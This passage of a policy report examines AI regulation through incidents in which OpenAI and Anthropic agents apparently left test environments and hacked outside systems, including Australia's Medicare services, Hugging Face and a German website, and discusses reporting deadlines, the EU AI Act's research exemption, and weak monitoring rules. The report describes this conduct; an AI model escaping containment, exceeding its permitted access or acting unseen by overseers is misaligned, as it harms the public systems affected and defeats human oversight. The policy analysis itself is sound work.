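| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails an address meant for tips from the public | 83 |
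| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the e-mail | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |

A legal deadline for reporting would have removed only part of this delay. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, a 15-day limit like California's would have brought the warning forward by two weeks, and a 72-hour limit like New York's by nearly four weeks. Neither would have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. It found out through a review of billions of past test and training runs.

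This is the strongest evidence so far that AI differs from the earlier technologies. Uber knew when it was ignoring a city's rules, and Massengill's chemist knew what he had put in the elixir, even if he did not know it was poisonous. A regulator that relies on company reports cannot learn what the companies have not noticed. It could require them to monitor their agents closely enough to notice, an ordinary kind of safety rule, but none of the three state laws sets a standard for such monitoring.

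Australian institutions also caused some of the delay. The e-mail went unread for almost 36 hours, and senior officials learned of it nine days after it arrived. The government has since set up a taskforce and plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

### Does EU law cover a laboratory's own tests?

It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers AI systems that are used internally, like the Medicare agent, or still being tested, like the models that attacked Hugging Face. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. In a separate incident in May, OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website.

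Some lawyers argue that the European Commission has no power over the agent hacks, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. Lawmakers wanted to let scientists experiment freely, and a model no customer can use seemed unlikely to harm anyone.

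The text also supports the opposite view. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and the developer of a powerful model must assess systemic risks from its development as well as its use. A company could reply that it never meant to test in the real world, because its agents were supposed to stay contained. Accepting that argument would have the strange result of protecting a laboratory whose containment fails but not one that openly runs a trial with the public.

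European courts may have to settle the matter, as they did when they took about three years to decide whether Uber was a transport company. Lawmakers could instead amend the exemption, and the nudification ban suggests that they could do so within a year if they agreed. The uncertainty comes from the wording of the law. Legislatures can regulate tests inside a company's data centre, as the internal-risk summaries in California's law show.

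### How much of the world's AI law is binding?

Most countries have no frontier developer to regulate. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined the rules of nineteen such countries and the EU as of the end of July. They looked for four kinds of provision: risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had at least three.

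Governments have mostly given the job of governing AI to existing institutions. Of the 144 bodies in the survey, four in five had mandates older than general-purpose AI, and only nine were dedicated AI regulators.

But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and the rest were in guidance, strategies, voluntary codes and bills. Three quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the survey required a developer to test its model. Many had set up bodies to evaluate models, but almost none of those bodies could act on what they found.

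Counting provisions is a crude measure, since one enforceable duty can matter more than ten pages of guidance. Older general-purpose law also applies to AI without mentioning it, as in the Air Canada case. Even so, the binding duties mostly fall on businesses that use AI, such as banks and online platforms, because regulators already supervised them. Schwab and colleagues found that prohibitions were nearly four times as likely to concern how a system is used as what it can do. A regulator that has only rules about use usually cannot act until somebody misuses the system.

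Scholars disagree about whether these countries should try to do more. Anton Leicht thinks they have little hope of constraining American developers and should concentrate on how people use AI at home. He cites EU delays and Washington's hostility to foreign rules. Schwab and colleagues reply that a country can close many of the gaps in its own law without waiting for an international agreement. The Medicare breach supports both views. Australia could have required OpenAI to report the breach promptly, but it could not have inspected the laboratory where the agent was running.
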